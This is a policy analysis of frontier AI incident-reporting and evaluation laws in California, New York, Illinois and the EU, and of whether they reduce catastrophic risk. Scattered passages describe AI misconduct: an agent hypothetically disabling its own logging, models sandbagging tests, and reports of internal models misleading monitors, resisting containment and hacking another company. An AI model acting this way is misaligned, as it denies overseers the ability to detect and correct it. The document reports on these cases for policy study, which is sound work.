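# Incident Reporting and Evaluation Rules for Frontier AI: Do They Reduce Catastrophic Risk or Give a False Sense of Safety?

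## What the rules require and how they are meant to reduce risk

Frontier models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the most capable AI models of their time. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed or begun to apply laws specifically for the companies that build them. The laws require these companies to report certain incidents to a public authority, publish how they handle the most serious dangers and, to differing degrees, test their models for dangerous capabilities. Supporters hope that learning about problems early will let somebody prevent worse ones. Critics say the requirements are too weak for the danger and may make the public feel safer than it is.

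The three American laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The first, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but it lets a company work out before training whether its model will be covered. The statute directs California's Department of Technology to weigh that advantage when it recommends changes to the definition each year.

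The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can enter this category if it crosses a compute threshold or if the Commission designates it. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

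The three American statutes define "catastrophic risk" narrowly and in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

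A chatbot whose bad medical advice harmed thousands of people one at a time would not meet that test, and neither would a stock-market crash, because the statutes do not count lost equity value as damage. The European notion is wider, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

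### Reporting, evaluation, disclosure and licensing

A government can place four easily confused kinds of duty on a developer. A reporting duty requires the company to tell an authority about an event after it happens. An evaluation duty requires it to run structured tests for danger in what a model can do or tends to do, usually before anything has gone wrong. A disclosure duty requires it to publish information, whether or not the information comes from a test. A licensing requirement bars it from proceeding until an authority has looked at the evidence and agreed. A carmaker meets all four when it tells a regulator about a brake failure, crash-tests a new car, prints the fuel consumption on a sticker and waits for approval before selling.

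None of the four laws creates a licence in this sense. The New York and Illinois laws come closest in their wording, but the filing they require is a form of registration. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement need only give names, addresses, owners and contact details, and neither law lets the receiving office refuse it because a model looks dangerous. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day.

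None of the American laws specifies a test that a developer must run. Each requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them and applies safeguards. Each also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. The duty to test therefore depends on what the developer writes, and a developer can weaken it by writing a vague framework. *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act imposes the duty directly. It requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

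The American laws are most detailed on disclosure. By the time it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions. The statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only within the company requires no public report. For internal use, the developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, by default every three months.

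### The four laws side by side

The table gives the main terms as of early December 2026. The New York terms come from the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois terms come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally Senate Bill 315. The European column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the Code as voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

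| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 (most provisions) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | As California | As California | Providers of models with systemic risk (threshold 10^25 operations) |
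| What they must report | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | As California | As California | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| What they must assess or publish | Safety framework; transparency report | As California | As California, plus a yearly independent audit | Model evaluations and risk mitigation; under the Code, a Model Report before market release |
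| To whom incidents go | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days by type of harm |
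| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | As New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only two of the four columns describe rules that are already binding. Most of California's law took effect at the start of 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal the state now runs, where developers and members of the public can file reports. New York's governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the Illinois law was signed on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Illinois will be the first state to require an independent audit. The auditor will examine the developer's internal controls and check whether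 it has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure duties, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

The rest of the United States has few rules to describe. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, reported for Reuters in September that no single federal law is aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it unless the case also involves something like a data breach or an effect on investors.

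The reporting deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, which leaves a company some room to say that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. New York and Illinois start counting once the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This removes most of that room, and may matter more than the difference between 15 days and three. All of these deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the laws define narrowly, generally requiring death, injury or a model's deception of its own developer.

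The American penalty clauses also have a gap. In all three states, every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that trains a model above the threshold and earns less than $500 million must report, but the penalty clause does not cover it if it fails to do so.

In Europe the deadlines depend on the harm. Signatories of the Code have 2 days to report when a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, or when they reasonably suspect that it has, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest deadline for a first report is 15 days. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*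 (2025) also lists updates every 4 weeks until the company has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

The EU's enforcement powers are new, and accounts written before August 2026 describe them as still to come. The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but legislators delayed the article on fines by a year, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, a separate category, but did not change the start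 date for these powers.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

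### How a report could prevent a catastrophe

A report can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. California's legislature wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that timely reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's legislature copied the sentence but kept only "monitor effectively". This may just be a drafting choice, but it drops the government's response from the explanation of how reporting reduces risk.

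Suppose an AI agent working on a developer's internal code switches off the logging system that should record its actions, and nobody is hurt. This event can make a later, worse one less likely only if somebody notices it, the company reports it, somebody works out why it happened, and somebody acts on that understanding. The lesson must also reach everyone else who runs similar agents and could suffer the same failure. The laws support some of these five steps much more than others.

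Legal deadlines for reporting an incident apply only after a company notices it, so a company that never notices never has to report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signs that a serious incident is on its way are often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time a provider learns of the incident. The European Code therefore requires signatories to watch outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to tell them about problems. The American statutes require large developers to describe how they identify incidents but do not set a standard for how well they must do it.

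The laws address reporting more fully than any other step, with deadlines, penalties, channels for the public and, in California and Illinois, protection for employees who come forward. A company still has to decide that an event meets the legal definition, and it may fear that a report will be treated as a confession. The Commission has tried to ease that fear by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though according to act legal, it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

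Whether anyone can understand an incident depends largely on what the report contains. The American forms require a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and, in the forms the states must provide, a note on whether the incident involved internal use. An official could learn from this that an agent switched off a logging system, but probably not why. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code requires the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. New York's office may add to the information required after an incident.

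Either the developer or a government can act. The developer can repair its own logging without anyone's permission. The American statutes require the office that receives reports to review them and allow it to share them with other public bodies, but that office, unlike the AI Office, has no authority under the statutes to order a fix.

The rules are weakest at spreading lessons from one developer's incident to other developers. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws because a detailed account of a failure can help an attacker. Each state will instead produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary for its governor and legislature. California's is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. None of the three statutes requires officials to warn other developers that their agents may share a reported fault. A year is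 a long time to wait for a warning in this industry, and aggregation may remove the technical detail that other developers' engineers would need.

The weakness extends beyond American states. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assesses 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This figure covers institutions as they exist on paper, so the share with arrangements that work could be lower.

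### How an evaluation could prevent one

Evaluations can reduce risk before any incident occurs, but they also depend on several steps. For example, a model might be able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Someone has to test for that specific danger, and the test has to reveal what the model can do, including what a determined user could coax from it. Someone then has to recognise that the result is too dangerous, which is much easier if the company set a threshold beforehand. The company has to add safeguards that work or hold the model back. Other developers whose models reach the same capability have to do the same, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model.

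The safety frameworks also help with recognition and action, because they make large developers commit in advance to thresholds and a response. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk discourages companies from hiding bad results, although it exempts statements made in good faith. Under the European Code, developers send the Model Report to the AI Office before they put the model on the market, so a regulator could in principle intervene in time. The American transparency report need not be published until the day of release.

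Evaluation rules have different weak points from incident reporting. Competitors can read a published evaluation the same day, but the test may have missed the danger. An incident proves that a problem can occur, whereas a reassuring test result may mean either that the model is safe or that the testers missed something, and the result looks the same in both cases.

### The arithmetic of five links

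Suppose that each of the five links holds 70% of the time, and that the links are independent, meaning that success at one tells you nothing about success at another. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168,

or about 17%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI incidents, and the 70% is only an illustration. But the multiplication does explain how a system can look respectable at every stage and still fail five times out of six. For the whole chain to hold half the time, each link would have to hold about 87% of the time.

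The chain also shows that improving the weakest link helps most. If four links each work 90% of the time and one works 30% of the time, the whole chain works about 20% of the time. Raising one strong link to 100% brings that to about 22%, while raising the weak link by the same ten points brings it to about 26%. A law that shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours does little good if the resulting summaries contain too little detail to be useful.

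The 17% estimate assumes that the links are independent, but they share causes, so it can mislead in either direction. A developer with a serious safety team is more likely to notice an incident, report it honestly and find out why it happened. Suppose half of all incidents occur at careful developers, where each link holds 95% of the time, and half at careless ones, where each holds 45% of the time. Each link still holds 70% of the time on average, but the whole chain now holds in about 40% of cases instead of 17%. At the careless developers, however, it holds in less than 2% of cases, and the next catastrophe may well come from one of them.

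The links can also work against each other. The more serious the event, the more a company stands to lose by admitting it. And if a model deceives the people who monitor it, the deception is both the danger and the reason they fail to notice it. If success at one link made failure at another more likely, the chain could hold less than 17% of the time, even if each link held 70% of the time.

This picture is also too simple in other ways. A link can partly succeed, as when an authority roughly understands an event and issues a partial warning. Some benefits don't require every link, as when a developer fixes its own fault without telling the state. The same fault may also produce several incidents, each with its own chance of getting through every link. With five independent chances of 17% each, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 60%, but the chances are unlikely to be independent,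 because a company that concealed the first incident is likely to conceal the next for the same reasons.

### How much risk, compared with what?

If every step in the chain works 17% of the time, the rules remove less than 17% of the risk. Some catastrophes would happen without any reportable event beforehand, and others would happen even after everyone had learned the lesson. Some lessons would also have spread without a law. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and companies sometimes disclose incidents when no law requires them to.

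The estimated benefit of a reporting law depends heavily on what would happen without it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40% of the catastrophic risk lies in events that would give a reportable warning first, and a lesson that reaches everyone prevents half of those events. If the chain holds 17% of the time, the law removes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.17, or about 3.4%, of the risk compared with a world in which no lesson ever spread. But if voluntary sharing would have carried the lesson 10% of the time anyway, the law adds only seven percentage points and removes about 1.4% of the risk, less than half the first estimate.

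The present rules can also be compared with stronger ones that legislators wrote and then gave up. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes two. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before training began. New York's original RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". People who think such rules were achievable will see the present ones as a loss, even if they remove some risk, while people who think the realistic alternative was no law at all will see them as a gain.

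The rules may not reduce risk overall. If a published framework or a filed report makes officials, customers or developers less careful than they would otherwise have been, the rules could add risk at one point while removing it at another. Each piece of evidence should therefore be used to assess how much these duties, taken as a whole, lower the probability of a catastrophe compared with a stated alternative that could really have existed.

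## The case that the rules are too weak and give false comfort

Critics of the new laws claim that the duties do little to reduce catastrophic risk. They also claim that the duties make people believe the risk has fallen further than it has, so that officials, customers or staff take less care. The second claim needs more evidence than the first, because a rule can be weak without misleading anyone.

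### Who wants stronger rules and who wants development to stop

Some critics want the same kind of law, but much stronger. The best known is Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and now finds it inadequate. As a state senator, he first introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, but settled for SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the earlier bill in 2024. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reports a state official's testimony that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report that summer's breach, in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wiener told the news site Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong."

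Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's AI safety bill, also called Newsom's veto a mistake and compared AI to national security, where governments plan before an attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California start work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control.

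Wiener's demands have grown since then. After winning a seat in Congress in November, he backed compulsory testing and audits, a kill switch and a strong federal regulator, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reported that by 3 December he wanted Congress to cap the computing power used for AI research and training. He also wanted it to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors, until strong guardrails exist. That comes close to halting part of frontier development. In September, though, he had stopped short of calling for a full pause, noting that anyone can already download open models, many of them developed overseas.

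Other critics think no reporting or testing duty can be enough and that AI development must slow or stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, has published some of the most detailed arguments for this view. Senator Bernie Sanders has put a version of it into a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

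Four non-profits that share this view, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They sued under California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance. No court had ruled on the claims by the next day, when Bot Mutiny published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

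Much of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the defendants' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They write that the defendants "are not wrong" about the danger but have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm.

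In a separate case, Florida's attorney general has made a milder request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). That would work more like a licence than a ban.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 open letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world slow automated AI research if it needs to. It does not call for a slowdown, though it is often read that way. The modest request may explain why Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI could all sign. Some signatories went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

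These critics draw on five arguments, and the remedy each wants depends largely on which arguments they accept. Those who think companies write their own standards too loosely can ask for a better law, but faster reports or more tests would do little to satisfy those who think that warnings will come too late and that tests cannot establish safety.

### Reports come after the event

Incident reporting rules work by using what people learn from one event to prevent the next. They therefore cannot protect anyone from the worst event, such as one that killed most people or permanently ended human control over AI, because there would be no later event to prevent.

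*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer that MIRI published in spring 2025, contrasts frontier AI with cars. People drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many died as a result, but society could survive learning slowly because car crashes do not end civilisation. The essay puts the worst case for frontier AI at the extinction of all life on Earth.

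Incident reporting is meant to help people learn from smaller failures that come before a catastrophe and closely resemble it. The argument therefore works only if such failures will not happen, or will happen too late for anyone to use them. The first could be true if a model behaved well until it was capable enough to succeed at something terrible. Wiener has the second in mind when he says that lawmakers cannot "take a year or two to figure it out".

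If only 5% of catastrophic risk comes from events that give a usable warning first, even a perfect reporting system can remove at most 5% of the risk. This limit doesn't apply to evaluations, because a developer can test a model before any incident has happened.

### Companies write their own standards

The American laws hold a developer to a safety framework that it largely writes itself. A company can avoid months of delay by writing a vague framework instead of a strict one. It can therefore comply fully with the law while taking large risks, and a regulator who confirms compliance learns little about whether the company's models are safe. The November plaintiffs, quoted in Claims Journal, said that no other industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

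Critics doubt that SB 53 protects enough of the employees who might expose a lax framework. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to the bill had narrowed the group of workers who qualify. Compliance is also hard for outsiders to check. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

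This argument holds only if no outsider pushes the company to raise its standards. Customers, insurers, investors, a well-staffed enforcement agency or the auditors that Illinois will require could all do so. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, a lead author of the expert report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. The argument also applies less well to Europe, where the AI Act itself requires evaluations and the AI Office can judge the results.

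### MIRI's critique of five safety frameworks

The MIRI essay, written in a personal capacity rather than for the institute, compares the frameworks of five companies in an attempt to show how far company-written standards fall short. The oldest was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, xAI's only as a draft, and Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy that March. The essay focuses mostly on Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks it treats as the strongest.

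Collman and colleagues compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. A good framework should help a developer avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones it cannot yet detect. They found that most of the frameworks attempted the first task, some touched on the second, and the third was largely absent.

This standard comes from older industries. Petroleum companies distinguish known risks from unknown ones. A known risk has been documented and either mitigated or formally accepted by a manager. The companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to turn unknown risks into known ones. Nuclear operators must understand their plants well enough, and build in enough backups, that they can often recover from several unprecedented failures at once. NASA frequently publishes numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the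 thresholds at which it would halt.

None of the five AI frameworks set out a process for producing such numbers. The essay recommends that each developer publish its estimate of the total risk it creates, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger, and how much remaining risk it would accept. It concedes that some of these figures would be guesses, but argues that even a rough guess is useful because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

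Their second general complaint is that the frameworks treat test results as facts about the model. To show this, they inserted the missing words into the companies' sentences. For example, where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they added "we assess to" before "pose". The added words expose a case that the frameworks don't adequately address, in which a dangerous model tests as safe.

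The essay also lists gaps in particular documents:

- Anthropic had standards for deploying models and securing them against theft, but none for training, although training can itself be dangerous. It had also deleted an earlier promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.
- OpenAI allowed itself to keep developing models that it rated a "high" risk even after safeguards. At the "critical" level it could still continue work that it considered "safety-enhancing".
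- Google DeepMind wrote that its response to a warning "may" include a pause, which commits it to nothing.
- Meta considered only catastrophes for which it could trace a causal pathway and define a scenario to simulate.
- xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were unfinished.

The authors also give credit in places, for instance to Google DeepMind for covering models that deceive their developers.

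The demand for numbers is the easiest part of the critique to dispute. NASA can base its risk estimates partly on the failure rates of components it has tested many times, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. A published figure of 1% could mislead people as badly as a vague assurance if no solid evidence supported it. The complaint about missed dangers doesn't have this weakness, because a developer can plan for a test to miss a danger without knowing how often that will happen.

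At least four of the five companies have since revised their frameworks: OpenAI in April 2025, xAI in August 2025, Google DeepMind in September 2025, and Anthropic several times, with a full rewrite in February 2026. The essay's quotations are therefore out of date. Its main criticism still applies unless the new versions estimate the total risk and state how much of it the company would accept. SB 53, which came after the essay, does not require a framework to give either figure.

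### A passed test does not prove safety

Testers can prove that a model is able to design a working weapon by getting it to design one, but failing to do so doesn't prove that the model can't. Someone else may succeed later with better methods or more time, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. An evaluation therefore gives "a lower bound on capabilities, not an upper bound", as Collman and colleagues put it. On this view, a law gives false comfort if it leads officials to treat a pass as proof of safety.

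A passed test can still be good evidence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that the test never raises a false alarm but misses the capability 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.06 ÷ 0.76,

or about 8%. That is a large improvement on 30%, though for a capability that could kill thousands of people it may not be enough. If the test misses the capability 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 26%, and the test has taught the officials almost nothing.

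Almost no safety test in any industry can prove safety, so this limit alone does not show that AI evaluations are useless. Critics need to show that evaluations often miss dangers, or that nobody can estimate how often they do. To show that evaluations give false comfort, critics also need evidence that officials or the public treat a pass as proof of safety.

### Knowing about a danger does not stop anyone

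Even if every report arrived on time and every test worked, a developer that learned its next model was dangerous would still have to decide whether to stop. If it stopped alone, it would lose customers and investors to rivals, and the danger would remain because those rivals are building similar models. Each company therefore has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Better information does not change what they build unless somebody can make them stop together.

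*Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories work for AI companies, states that each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Companies that agree to slow down together may face legal trouble. In September 2026, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of coordinating to slow development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

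Accounts from inside the companies suggest that people there already know about the risks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. According to these sources, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

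Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

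The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. But the debate about internal use matters for the American laws because, if companies use their strongest models only internally, the public transparency reports will cover only the weaker ones.

The argument also requires that nobody else who could force a halt, such as a court, a legislature or the European AI Office, would act on the knowledge, and that the companies would not stop on their own. At least one company has stopped, though under outside pressure. After Florida filed its request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal.

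### A weak law can take the place of a strong one

Legislators have limited time for any one subject, and once a law is signed, they can say that they have dealt with it. Companies that expect some regulation have good reason to support a mild version. A weak law may then delay a strong one, and the delay can reduce safety by more than the weak law improves it.

Critics see this pattern in California. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. After the OpenAI breach, Mission Local asked Governor Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047, and a spokesperson replied that the question "ignores that the Governor signed subsequent legislation". A former OpenAI employee told the site that SB 1047 would have sped up the state's AI policy by about two years.

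A weak law could be worse than none if it delays a strong one. Suppose the weak law would remove 2% of each year's risk and the strong one 20%, and that without the weak law, the strong one would pass in three years. Over those three years, the weak law would remove a total of 6% of one year's risk. But each year of delay to the strong law would give up an 18% reduction, the difference between the two laws, so a delay of four months would cancel the weak law's benefit.

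That calculation assumes that a strong law was within reach and that the weak one reduced the pressure to pass it. The pressure has not disappeared in California. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. But OpenAI made that request only after its own models had escaped a test. If a weak first law instead gives officials the evidence and staff to pass a second one sooner, the same calculation favours the weak law.

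## The case that the rules build the ability to govern

Supporters of the new laws expect a modest first law to lead to a better one sooner. They think governments know too little about frontier AI to write good detailed rules, and that reporting and disclosure duties are a cheap way to learn. They therefore judge the laws less by how many accidents are prevented this year than by what the laws will enable governments to do in a few years.

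### The evidence dilemma

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics to advise California on frontier AI. Their working group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), built on an "evidence dilemma" that an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had described. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, and early choices tend to persist, as the history of the internet shows. But waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

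Bommasani and colleagues do not treat this as a reason to wait for disasters. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They also cite the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, which estimated that inaction could cost at least 5% of global output each year and action only 1%. Much of the information needed to make such projections for AI is missing. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

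Some invented numbers show when it pays to gather evidence first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that frontier AI is severely dangerous and will do 50 units of harm unless strict rules prevent it. Strict rules cost 10 units in lost benefits whether or not the danger is real. Passing them now costs 10, and never passing them costs 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average. Now suppose that a cheap reporting law reveals the truth within a year, and that dangerous AI would do 5 units of harm in that time. The average cost is

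0.3 × (10 + 5) = 4.5,

because the legislature pays for strict rules only if it needs them. If dangerous AI would do 25 units of harm in the first year, the average cost rises to 10.5, and the legislature should have acted at once. Waiting also loses if the reports teach officials nothing. They would then face the same choice a year later, with some of the harm already done.

### Trust, but verify

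The California Report answers the dilemma with "trust but verify". Companies understand their own models best, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose what they do, and outsiders check their claims. The report bases the case for checking partly on the tobacco and oil industries, where companies misrepresented what they knew about the harm their products did. It does not suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

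Bommasani and colleagues wanted several checks on developers, including incident reports, whistleblower protections and evaluations by outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer. They found that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and suggested legal protection for the researchers.

A press release on the California Senate's website presented SB 53 as drawing on these recommendations. But the law relies more on trust than on verification. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that companies largely write their own standards and that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. They still saw the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating" rules that other governments could copy.

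In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, published the fullest defence of this approach, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented. For example, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies while government bodies learn to verify what companies tell them. Early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports will shape California's approach for years.

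Singer, Bateman and colleagues admit that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two gaps are serious for a theory that depends on verification, because without good tests or full reports, the state has little to check companies' claims against.

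Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

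*Trust but Verify* discloses these moves and says that all five people had finished their work beforehand. The moves do not show that anyone slanted the analysis, and Chen's move brings expertise to an office that needs it. The overlap between the two reports is a better reason for caution. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, so some of the people defending the approach also helped design it.

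### What the rules could build

The most direct benefit of the rules is that they give governments information that only developers have, such as logs of what an agent did or the results of tests on an unreleased model. Developers differ widely in how much of this they offer to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their commitments to share information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, but seven of the 12 scored 25% or less, including OpenAI at 10%. A legal duty matters most for these low-scoring companies, although the scores measure written promises, which a company may exceed or break.

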